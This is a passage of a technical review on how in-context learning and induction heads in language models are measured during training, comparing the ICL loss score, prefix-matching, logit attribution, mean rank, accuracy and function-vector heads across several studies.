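Olsson and colleagues warn against concluding from the flat score after the phase change that in-context learning has finished developing. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during this stretch, so to hold the score at 0.4, the model has to lower its loss by the same amount from an ever lower starting point. That is probably harder. Early in training, a model can cut its loss a lot just by learning which tokens often follow which. Later it has used up these easy gains and may need new mechanisms to keep the score where it was.

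For this reason, they think the case for induction heads as the main source of in-context learning is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. The mechanism does change later. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task, emerge in the Pythia models around step 16,000, long after the induction heads.

It is still odd that growing ability and growing difficulty balance so exactly in models of such different sizes. Olsson and colleagues call the constant score "strange" rather than "shocking". They also suggest that what a model can learn from the context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways. Progress in those other ways would then not make the remaining in-context gains any harder, and the score could plateau without ability and difficulty offsetting each other.

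There is also a limit to how good any predictor of text can be, and this limit determines where the score must end up. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, start from the fact that the average loss at position *i* can't go below $h_i$, the uncertainty that remains about that token when one knows the true probabilities and all the tokens before it. Writing $e_i = L_i - h_i$ for a model's avoidable loss gives

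$$S = (h_{50} - h_{500}) + (e_{50} - e_{500})$$

A perfect model has no avoidable loss, so its score is $h_{50} - h_{500}$, which depends only on the text. A model's score can exceed this value before the model becomes perfect. In the invented example, if $h_{50}$ were 2.0 and $h_{500}$ were 1.8, the score would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.2 as the model approached perfection.

Nobody knows these minimum losses for natural language, but Riechers and colleagues calculated them for artificial sequences, and the small transformers they trained converged to those losses. One of their sequences is random except that it never has two 1s in a row. Only the previous token helps predict the next one, so a perfect model has all the useful context from the second token on. Its in-context learning score is therefore 0, even though it uses its context at every step.

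### A score that falls while few-shot performance improves

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues found such a fall in language models trained on ordinary text. They compared three ways to build a deep transformer. A dense model trains all its layers from the start. A depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly copies a block of four layers from around its middle until it reaches full depth, and each copy then trains separately. A looped model runs one block of layers twice for each prediction, so it has fewer separate weights.

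The dense models had 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and each grown or looped model matched one of them in final depth. Training used about 210 billion, 419 billion and 100 billion tokens respectively, with one run per model.

Kapl and colleagues averaged the loss over 21 positions at each end, to smooth out spikes at single positions:

$$S = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{j=40}^{60} L_j \;-\; \frac{1}{21}\sum_{j=490}^{510} L_j$$

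They calculated this on 10,000 long educational web documents. Separately, they measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks using F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.

In the 3-billion-parameter comparison, the dense, grown and looped models all improved in few-shot F1 during training while their in-context learning scores declined. The scores fell because the models improved more at early tokens than at late ones, as in the last row of the invented example. Judged by the score alone, these models would have appeared to be losing their ability to learn from context.

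This decline doesn't fit the plateau reported in 2022, so the plateau is clearly not a general rule. Longer training doesn't obviously explain the difference, because most of the full-scale models in the 2022 study also trained on well over 100 billion tokens. The cause is unclear because the two studies used different architectures, training texts and test texts.

The study by Kapl and colleagues has little bearing on the original jump. At the 3-billion-parameter size, its regular checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart, so the first comes at 4.7 billion tokens, near the end of the window Olsson and colleagues reported. Kapl and colleagues say their checkpoints are too far apart to resolve when induction heads first form.

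The final scores are also hard to read as a ranking. The grown and looped models both finished with higher scores than the dense model. But the grown model didn't match the dense model's loss until around token 1,000, and the looped model's loss was still higher at the end of the context, so the dense model was the best predictor of the three at tokens 50 and 500. The other two scored higher because their losses exceeded the dense model's by more at token 50 than at token 500.

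Kapl and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that growing and looping make a model benefit more from context. They have other evidence for this, since the grown model solved about 7 percentage points more of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test than the dense model did when given eight worked examples. On the 19 few-shot tasks, however, the looped model performed close to the dense one despite its higher in-context learning score. Without such tests, a high score could equally be due to poor prediction early in the text.

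At the 1.7-billion-parameter size, they tested a grown model after copying four of its layers but before any further training, and found a score of about −0.72, meaning the model was now much worse at token 500 than at token 50. Copying layers changes a network in a single operation, so this jump in the curve does reflect a discontinuity in the model.

### What a rise, a plateau and a fall each show

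A sharp rise in the score shows that, on the text used to measure it, late tokens quickly became easier to predict relative to early ones. If the loss at token 50 was falling at the same time, the model did begin to benefit more from a long context. On ordinary text, most of that gain probably comes from copying, so the rise is good evidence that the model has learned to copy, but not that it can do few-shot tasks. The jump that Olsson and colleagues found isn't the kind of artifact that exact match can create, because the loss was falling throughout and the derivative shows the change at all positions between 50 and 500.

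A plateau in the score shows only that the two losses are changing at the same rate. That rate may be zero, or the model may be improving quickly at both positions.

When the score falls, researchers can first check the loss at token 500. If that loss has risen, the model has become worse at predicting text with a long context. If it is still falling, the model has only improved faster at the start of the text than at token 500, and it may be better at few-shot tasks than before. Plotting the two losses separately would show which has happened, and it requires no extra measurements because researchers already need both losses to calculate the score.

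## Prefix-matching scores and other measurements of single attention heads

Researchers measure attention heads directly to find out when induction heads form, because a rise in the in-context learning score doesn't show which mechanism caused it. They usually use the prefix-matching score, which is a head's average attention, on repeated random tokens, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. Unlike exact match, this score has no thresholds, but it is still nonlinear because the softmax in the attention formula makes small weights grow slowly at first and then quickly.

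### Computing the score

Olsson and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones.
2. Write the sequence four times in a row, after a token that marks the start of the text.
3. Run the model and read off the head's attention weights. From the second copy on, every token has occurred before, so an induction head has a known target. If "lamp" came before "seven" in the first copy, the target at the second "lamp" is "seven".
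4. Average the weight on the targets, then average the result over ten such sequences.

Later studies changed the recipe. Aoyama and colleagues repeat 50 random tokens once. If $\alpha(i,j)$ is the head's attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, their score is

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} \alpha(i,\; i-49)$$

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced which training texts help induction heads form. To compute a head's prefix-matching score, they drew a sequence of 8 to 20 tokens, repeated it once, and averaged the results over 100 such sequences. The last column of the table gives the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly and does no prefix matching.

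| Study | Test sequence | Heads plotted | Score for even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four copies | Every head, or a sample of 100 in large models | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50 tokens, two copies | The best head | 0.014 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 tokens, two copies | One chosen head per model | 0.05 |

The choice of heads can change the shape of the curve more than the choice of sequence. A model with six layers of twelve heads has 72 curves, one per head, and most of them stay low. If three heads rise from 0.02 to 0.9 and the rest stay at 0.02, the mean over all heads rises only from 0.02 to 0.057.

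The transition width changes too if the heads form at different times. Suppose three heads each have a transition width of 0.2 billion tokens, centred at 1, 2 and 3 billion. The best-head curve rises once, at 1 billion tokens, and is about as steep as a single head's curve. The mean rises in three steps, with a transition width of about 2.1 billion tokens.

A plot of one head can also mislead, because heads can swap roles. When Chen and colleagues altered the training data of a 160-million-parameter model, one head's score ended up 0.26 lower than it did without the change, while other heads scored higher.

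### The S-shaped curve built into attention

A head first gives every position a raw score. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose there are *n* positions, and the target's raw score is higher by *s* than the scores of all the others, which are tied. The target's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}, \qquad \ln\frac{w}{1-w} = s - \ln(n-1)$$

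With 100 positions, the weight changes like this:

| Score advantage *s* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight *w* | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The weight reaches 0.1 when the advantage is 2.4, and 0.9 when it is 6.8. If *s* grows by one unit every 100 million training tokens, the weight stays below 0.1 for the first 240 million tokens and then climbs to 0.9 over the next 440 million. A plot of the weight shows a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, even though *s* grew steadily.

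A longer test sequence delays the rise in attention weight without changing its steepness. With 10 positions, the weight is already 0.1 when *s* is 0, and it reaches 0.9 when *s* is 4.4. With 1,000 positions, it reaches 0.1 at 4.7 and 0.9 at 9.1. Two studies could therefore report different onsets for the same checkpoints only because one used longer sequences.

This nonlinearity is part of the model's computation, whereas exact match is a rule that researchers apply to the model's output. The attention weight multiplies the information that the head copies from the target, so a head with a weight of 0.01 on the target passes on almost nothing from it, even if *s* has been growing steadily. The delay is therefore real in the head's behaviour, but the plot does not show the earlier growth in *s*.

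In a real run, *s* may not grow at a constant rate. Training adjusts *s* according to how *s* affects *w*, and the slope of *w* with respect to *s* is $w(1-w)$, which is about 0.01 when *w* is 0.01 and 0.25 when *w* is one half. Training may therefore push *s* up weakly at first and more strongly as *w* approaches one half. In that case, *w* would rise more steeply than in the example.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the influence of the training data, at least, is steady. For Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated how much each training text strengthened or weakened an induction head. In the smallest model, the head's prefix-matching score climbed steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000, yet the most helpful texts were spread evenly over the period they analysed. When they used helpful texts from earlier, middle and later stages of training in steps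 1,400 to 1,500, texts from all three stages strengthened the head more than random texts did. A burst of unusually useful data therefore doesn't explain the steep rise. In their models the score typically rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, which by the softmax formula requires an increase of only about 2 in *s*.

### A measure taken from the weights

Olsson and colleagues also calculated a measure of matching that can exceed 1. They multiplied the weight matrices of an earlier head and a later head to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row A and column B measures how strongly the current token A draws the later head's attention to a position right after a B. An induction head needs large entries on the diagonal, where A and B are the same token.

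The sum of the table's diagonal is its trace, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so the paper calls the measure the trace of the query-key eigenvalues. Queries and keys are the two sets of numbers that a head compares to produce its raw scores. For each later head, the researchers combined the tables for all earlier heads, giving more weight to the heads that attend mostly to the previous token.

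The trace might rise more gradually than the prefix-matching score because it is closer to *s* than to *w*, but it also involves nonlinearities. The earlier heads are weighted using their attention, which has already been through a softmax. The table is also a product of the numbers that represent the tokens and four trained matrices from the two heads. If four factors each grew linearly from zero to full size over a time *T*, their product would reach 10% of its final value at 0.56*T* and 90% at 0.97*T*, giving a transition width of 0.41*T*, about half that of a single factor.

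The published results don't show whether the prefix-matching score or the trace rises more gradually. Olsson and colleagues plot both over training and report that they correlate well in small attention-only models, but well-correlated curves can still differ in steepness. The paper gives no transition width for either measure and doesn't describe the trace as more gradual.

They do report a bend in the trace at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change, when the training schedule reduced weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). A prefix-matching score close to 1 would hardly show such a change. With 100 positions, increasing *s* from 8 to 9 raises the attention weight only from 0.97 to 0.99. Conversely, adding the same amount to every entry of the table would raise the trace without changing any attention weights.

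### Matching without copying

A high prefix-matching score shows only that a head attends to the right token, but an induction head must also promote that token as the next prediction. Olsson and colleagues measure this with a separate copying score. They feed the model 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities. They subtract the average logit, keep only the positive values, and calculate what share of their total belongs to the token the head attends to. They then rescale this share to run from −1, where the head promotes only other tokens, to 1, where it promotes only the attended one.

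A head's prefix-matching and copying scores can differ widely. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copies text verbatim scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head that helps with translation scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, perhaps because later layers process its output further. In the two largest models, a few heads have high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. They would look like induction heads on a plot of prefix matching, although they don't meet the definition.

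Matching a single token also misses some of what these heads do. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealized version that attended only to exact matches of the current token and to the first token in the text. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

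Chen and colleagues provide less direct evidence that matching alone is an incomplete measure. They rank training texts by their influence on a head, using a probe, which is a number that describes how well the head works. Their main probe is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token it should copy. Texts selected with a probe of matching alone strengthened the head less. This makes sense because better matching lowers the loss only if the head also copies the token it attends to. But the comparison is about which texts help a head form, so it doesn't show whether copying appears before or after matching.

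The same researchers also measured how far the correct token's logit drops when they remove the head. In the 14-million-parameter model, this drop grew during the same window as the prefix-matching score. Logits aren't capped at 1, so the cap on attention weights can't fully explain the steep rise. But the head's output is proportional to its attention weight, so the softmax delay also affects the drop in the logit.

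### When chance looks like an induction head

In a very short context, a head can score highly without matching anything. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with contexts as short as four tokens and shortened the test to fit. With four tokens, the test is A B A B, and uniform attention at the last position puts 0.25 on the target. The target is also always the token before the current one, so a previous-token head would get a perfect score.

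To set a threshold, Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention. A head had to score 0.72 in a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 in one of 8 and 0.16 in one of 16 to exceed chance at the 1% level. A score of 0.3 would be far above chance on a 100-token test but would fall below the threshold with 8 tokens. The models with these three context lengths had fairly high scores that stayed roughly flat throughout training, and the researchers concluded that these models had formed no induction heads.

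A plot of the best head needs a stricter threshold than a plot of one head, because the best of several heads is more likely to pass by chance. The two-layer models in that study have 16 heads, so if each had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 15% of the time.

Longer contexts lower the chance level but don't remove the problem. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found this with a different measure. Xu's test hides one pair of random tokens, A B, in 256 tokens of text and ends with a second A. A head's selectivity is its attention to B divided by a baseline for the other positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50, which means roughly a fifth or more of its attention goes to B.

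To check for noise, Xu calculated selectivity for randomly chosen targets at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 throughout training, but the largest value varied from 7 to 767 because some heads concentrate on a single position, which is occasionally the random target. At the end of training, 33 of the model's 128 heads had an induction selectivity above the 99th percentile of the noise, but only a handful passed the threshold of 50. The number of "induction heads" in one checkpoint can therefore vary several-fold with the threshold.

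### Induction heads and attention sinks in three larger models

Xu used this measure to find when induction heads formed in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 1 billion for each token.

Xu also identified when attention sinks appear during training. These are heads that put much of their attention on the first token, regardless of what it is. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head that finds no match must still put its attention somewhere. This may explain why, as Olsson and colleagues note, some heads that match well on real text get anomalously low prefix-matching scores when the test omits the start token.

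The table gives the first checkpoint at which each model passed two milestones, in billions of training tokens.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least half of all heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks, counted in tokens, in OLMo and OLMoE. The exact ratio is uncertain because the checkpoints are far apart. The last checkpoint before the sink milestone was at 117 billion tokens for OLMo and 104 billion for OLMoE, and each model could have reached the milestone at any point after that. Even if they reached it immediately afterward, induction heads formed about five times earlier. In Pythia, the first sinks appear at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, so it is unclear which formed first.

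The dates for induction heads are upper limits. OLMoE already has induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. In the main analysis of Pythia, the head that ends up strongest had a selectivity of 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Xu's noise check includes a checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens, where the best head already had a selectivity of 125, so at least one strong head had formed by then. This fits the rise around step 1,000 that Yin and Steinhardt found in the same model family. Xu's study has too few checkpoints to show how steeply induction heads form.

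Xu's findings about sharpness concern the sinks. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In Pythia it rose from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion. In OLMoE it also rose in stages, from 4% at 20 billion to 42% at 104 billion and 76% at the end. Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on the same data and attributes the difference between them to architecture. Xu attributes the difference between Pythia and OLMo to data, since both models are dense.

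The evidence for this is weak because there is only one run per model and the contrast in sharpness depends on the horizontal axis. OLMo's share of sinks rose by 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or 0.43 points per billion. Pythia's rose faster, by about 2 points per billion between 1 and 6 billion tokens, and OLMoE's rose slightly faster, by 0.46 points per billion between 20 and 104 billion. OLMo's rise looks much sharper on a logarithmic axis because it came later, when 147 billion tokens was little more than a doubling of the training so far. The share of sinks also depends on how many heads pass a threshold, so it can jump when many heads pass it at about the same time, even if each one changes slowly.

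Xu found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. In each model, the first and final sets of induction heads share only about a third of their combined members. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint fell in selectivity from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end, while another head rose from 25 to 165. A plot of the best head at each checkpoint would hide this replacement, and a plot of either early head alone would suggest that the model had lost its induction ability.

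A head with low selectivity can still contribute to induction. When Xu removed the OLMoE head whose selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1, the model's accuracy on the induction test dropped by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of only about 4–5%. The head had come to attend to the earlier A instead of the B after it, and finding the earlier A appears to be a step in the same computation. Another head had attended to earlier copies of the current token throughout training, and its induction selectivity never exceeded 1. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for randomly chosen heads in the same layer.

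## Accuracy, rank and logit contribution compared on the same training runs

To find out how much the apparent timing of induction depends on the measure, researchers need several measures taken from the same checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues come closest to providing them. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), the first version of their study, used only prefix matching. Their 2026 revision adds three other measures.

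### Four measures from one test

All four measures use a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice in a row. Two describe single heads, and their curves show the best head at each checkpoint. The other two describe the whole model.

The first head measure is the prefix-matching score. The second is logit attribution, which measures how much a head pushes the model towards the correct next token. The researchers calculate it in much the same way as the copying score of Olsson and colleagues, as a ratio between the correct token's positive logit and those of the other tokens in the test sequence. Unlike the copying score, which counts a head's promotion of whichever token it attends to, logit attribution counts only its promotion of the correct token. It also includes only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

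Logit attribution is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the size of the head's effect. A head that adds 0.02 to the correct token's logit and 0.01 to all the others combined would hardly change the model's predictions, but it gets the same score as a head that adds 2 and 1.

The two model-level measures both test what Aoyama and colleagues call associative recall, the ability to predict B after A B ... A. Recall accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy at which the model's most probable token is the correct one. Mean rank is the average place of the correct token when one sorts the whole vocabulary by probability, so 1 is perfect. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's top choice at position *i*, $x_i$ the correct token and $r_i$ its rank, then

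$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_i = x_i], \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} r_i$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If every token is equally likely to be drawn for the test, a model that ignores the context has an expected mean rank of about 25,000, no matter which tokens it prefers.

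### The runs

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Each model has 30 checkpoints, spaced 1 million tokens apart early in training, then 10 million, then 100 million from 100 million tokens onward. They also measured six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

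The four curves come from a 125-million-parameter model trained on batches of 16 sequences with 128 tokens each. All four measures change abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy rises slightly later than the rest.

The two head measures should agree to some extent, because logit attribution depends on where a head attends as well as what it copies. A head that attends to the wrong position will usually promote the wrong token. Olsson and colleagues point out that different weight matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies, so a head could in principle learn either without the other. The agreement between the head measures and mean rank is more informative, because mean rank is calculated without looking inside the model.

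### Why accuracy moves last

Accuracy changes only when the correct token becomes the top-ranked token. Aoyama and colleagues note that a model can move it from last place (rank 50,257) to second without any change in accuracy.

A simplified model shows how large the resulting delay can be. Suppose that without copying, the logits of all 50,257 tokens are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that induction raises the correct token's logit.

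| Boost to the correct token's logit | Mean rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,129 | 0% |
| 1 | 12,050 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3,950 | 2% |
| 3 | 850 | 12% |
| 4 | 120 | 41% |
| 5 | 11 | 77% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 95% |

Mean rank has completed 90% of its fall when the boost reaches 2.3, but accuracy completes the first 10% of its rise only at 2.9. If the boost grew at a constant rate, mean rank would therefore finish most of its fall before accuracy had risen much. Accuracy would not change more abruptly, though, because going from 10% to 90% of its rise takes an increase of about 2.7 in the boost, compared with about 2.1 for the same portion of mean rank's fall.

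The mean-rank curve bears on the argument that emergent abilities are artifacts of measurement. If the model had slowly improved at copying while accuracy stayed at zero, its mean rank should have fallen gradually from the start, since even a logit boost of 1 halves it. Instead, it dropped abruptly around when the heads formed, which is hard to explain as an effect of the accuracy threshold.

Mean rank can also mislead, because an early fall may reflect a cruder kind of copying than induction. A model that had learned only that tokens from the context are likely to recur might rank the 50 tokens it has seen above all others, in random order. Its mean rank would be about 25, which is 99.9% of the possible improvement, but its accuracy would be just 2%. Small transformers do go through a stage like this on some artificial data. In a 2024 experiment by Edelman and colleagues, cited by Aoyama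 and colleagues, models first predicted symbols according to how often each had occurred in the context, and only later according to which symbol had followed the current one.

Aoyama and colleagues also report that recall always improves after the head measures do, which they relate to Reddy's 2024 account of why heads form before accuracy rises. The threshold explains why accuracy lags behind mean rank, but the model's output can also lag behind a head because a head that attends to the right token must still influence the logits enough to outweigh the parts of the model that favour other tokens.

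### A model that seems to fail

The choice of measure can decide whether a model appears to have the ability at all. In the runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, the model trained with a batch size of 512 never appears to learn the recall task when judged by accuracy, but its mean rank drops abruptly. Aoyama and colleagues call the impression from accuracy false and use the case to argue for plotting several measures.

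The drop in mean rank alone shows that the model had begun to use the context, but not that it had learned induction. The formula fitted to prefix matching gives an onset of about 410 million tokens for this setting, well before the run ends, which strengthens the case for induction. However, larger batches led to weaker induction heads, with a lower final prefix-matching score. The correct token may have risen far in the ranking without often reaching first place.

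The run may also have been too short for accuracy to rise. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, 1 billion tokens amounts to about 1,900 updates, compared with about 61,000 at a batch size of 16. The training schedule was also lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run. But the Pythia models used batches twice as large and contexts twice as long, and the researchers could still assign an accuracy onset to each.

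### One onset law per measure

Aoyama and colleagues dated the onset of each measure by the first bend in its curve, then fitted the same formula to the four sets of dates:

$$U = e^{\alpha}\, B^{\beta}\, C^{\gamma}\, M^{\delta}$$

Here *U* is the number of updates at onset, *B* the batch size, *C* the context length and *M* the model size. The regressions cover 35 models and leave out those with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which formed no induction heads. The table gives the fitted exponents, with 95% confidence intervals for the batch-size exponents, and what they imply for a batch 32 times larger.

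| Measure | Batch exponent β | Context exponent γ | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.37 (−0.46 to −0.28) | −0.61 | 3.6 times earlier | 8.9 times later |
| Logit attribution | −0.37 (−0.47 to −0.28) | −0.65 | 3.6 times earlier | 8.8 times later |
| Mean rank | −0.52 (−0.66 to −0.38) | −0.49 | 6.1 times earlier | 5.3 times later |
| Accuracy | −0.59 (−0.71 to −0.47) | −0.79 | 7.7 times earlier | 4.2 times later |

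The last two columns show opposite effects of batch size because each update with the larger batch processes 32 times as many tokens. In either unit, the measured effect of batch size on when induction arrives differs about twofold between prefix matching and accuracy.

The difference in exponents also means that the delay between the onset of prefix matching and the onset of accuracy varies. For a small model trained with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the fitted formulas put the onset of accuracy at roughly three times as many tokens as the onset of prefix matching, a delay that looks small on a logarithmic axis covering the whole run. With 512 sequences, the ratio shrinks to about 1.4, and for the batches and contexts used in Pythia it is close to 1. If the formulas are right, accuracy rises late mainly when training uses small batches.

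The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The intervals for prefix matching and accuracy nearly overlap, and the regressions don't test the difference directly. The prefix-matching exponent also changed between analyses. The first version of the study found −0.51 on models trained for ten passes over a smaller sample of 100 million tokens, and a later fit to six settings with three random seeds each gave −0.47. Both values lie outside the interval in the table and are closer to the exponent for mean rank. The batch-512 run also makes the accuracy exponent less reliable. Its accuracy curve hardly rises and so has no clear bend, but the run has a large influence on the fitted slope because it is at the extreme of the range.

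The plots add to this doubt. Aoyama and colleagues observe that batch size and context length clearly change the onset and steepness of the curves for logit attribution and mean rank, but that the changes are less pronounced for accuracy. Yet accuracy has the largest fitted exponents. Both can be true, since a low curve can start rising at very different times without looking very different, but together they make the accuracy law harder to trust than the others.

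Model size had no statistically significant effect on any of the four measures, but the results don't rule out an effect. For prefix matching, the 95% interval for δ runs from −0.13 to 0.13, so a model 100 times larger could form induction heads anywhere from about 1.8 times earlier to 1.8 times later. For mean rank, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.33, so the change could come up to 4.5 times later in the larger model.

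The context exponent may also hold only over part of the range. Longer contexts help induction heads form by supplying more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but they also give a head more positions to search. In additional runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the onset sometimes came later as the context grew. The researchers suspect that the harder search had begun to outweigh the benefits, but they haven't confirmed this or established that the reversal is systematic.

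### Training data on which the measures disagree

In further experiments, Aoyama and colleagues generated training data with controlled repetition. They varied its frequency (the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context) and its reliability (the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before). In "A B C A B D B E", three of the eight tokens are repeats: the second A and the last two Bs. Only the second A counts towards reliability, because it is followed by B again, while neither of the later Bs is followed by C.

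Reliability mattered more than how common repeats were. In the first version of the study, models formed induction heads when only 10% of tokens were repeats, as long as reliability was above 10%. At 10% reliability, none did, however common the repeats were.

Prefix matching and logit attribution give the same boundary between the data on which induction heads form and the data on which they don't. The boundary is less sharp when measured by accuracy. Just inside it, some models have strong induction heads by both head measures but still recall poorly. The two head measures also sometimes differ on how strong the heads are. With frequency and reliability both at 90%, the prefix-matching score is among the highest, but logit attribution is only moderate and lower than in some models trained on less repetitive data.

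The clearest disagreement comes from a third set of experiments, in which the researchers designed the process that generates the tokens. In some versions, each token affects which token is likely to come next, as in real language. In others, the process draws every token independently. The researchers then imposed the chosen rates of repetition on both kinds of process.

When they combined independent tokens with 90% frequency and 90% reliability, prefix matching stayed low and the other three measures indicated success. The models recalled the right token, and at least one head promoted it directly, but no head attended strongly to the position where induction heads normally look. Judged by prefix matching alone, dependence between neighbouring tokens is necessary for induction heads to form, and the first version of the study concluded exactly that. The other measures contradict it. (The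 generated text isn't truly independent, because the forced repetitions themselves link each token to the next.)

Aoyama and colleagues don't explain this result, but suggest that such heads might use an alternative mechanism. The definitions of the measures allow at least two possibilities, which the study doesn't test. A head could put 10% of its attention on the target and the rest on a position from which it copies nothing. Its prefix-matching score would be 0.1, but its logit attribution could be close to the maximum, because the ratio isn't affected by attention that copies nothing. Alternatively, an earlier layer could copy the target token to a neighbouring position, and the later head could read it from there, which wouldn't count towards its prefix-matching score.

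Xu found OLMoE heads that matter for induction but hardly attend to the target, which is related evidence that attention to the expected position isn't a complete test. Those heads may not have promoted the next token themselves, so they aren't a direct match for the heads in the unexplained case.

Where repetition was scarcer, with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, all four measures gave the same result. Induction heads formed only when the data had neighbouring tokens that depended on each other, groups of tokens that behaved alike, and a few very common tokens while most were rare, as in natural language.

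### How far the comparison reaches

None of the four measures is the loss or the probability of the correct token, so the study can show that a rank improves abruptly alongside accuracy, but not how the log-probability changed at the time. It mainly compares when the measures start to change. The researchers report slopes after the onset for prefix matching, but no transition widths for the four measures, so the results support the claim that accuracy rises later but provide little evidence about whether it rises more steeply.

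The models trained for the study have at most 350 million parameters, and most settings have a single random seed. Repeat runs with three seeds gave similar onsets, but they cover only six settings, and the formulas for accuracy and mean rank have no such support. The evidence from models above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia, which also differs from the other models in its training data. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of texts that is much more repetitive than the web text used for the others. In passages of 1,024 tokens, a repeated token is followed by the same token as before about 54% of the time in the Pile, compared with 14% in the web text.

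All four measures also come from the same narrow task, copying random tokens. A model has few ways to do this other than induction, so the task is a good test of when that mechanism appears. But a model that can copy random tokens may still be unable to infer a task from a few worked examples.

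## Few-shot task scores, which can rise at other times than induction measures

Few-shot scores often rise later or more slowly than induction measures. This is either because the few-shot score measures the same ability on a different scale, as exact match does with the probability of a single token, or because it measures a different ability that develops at a different time or rate.

Disabling parts of a model can show whether two scores depend on the same underlying quantity. If both are increasing functions of one quantity, they can rise at very different times, but they must move in the same direction and give the same ranking of any two damaged models. If the first score drops more when researchers disable attention heads in set A than in set B, and the second drops more when they disable set B, then no change of scale can turn one score into the other.

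### Function-vector heads

Copying can't solve every few-shot task. If a prompt lists "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" and stops after "Egypt:", the answer, "Cairo", isn't in the prompt. Function-vector heads are attention heads that carry a compact code for such a task, here roughly "name the capital". If researchers extract this code and add it to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model can often do the task.

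Yin and Steinhardt identify these heads in three steps:

1. They run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and average each head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and record the probability of the right answer *y*.
3. They run the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ again, but replace one head's output *a* with its average $\bar{a}$ from the first step.

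The head's function-vector score is the gain in probability, averaged over dozens of tasks:

$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Still, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the idea, reports that the heads with the largest effect attend most strongly to the answers in the worked examples, much as an induction head would, but that several of them show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

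This overlap had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads, which seemed to confirm that induction drives few-shot learning. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

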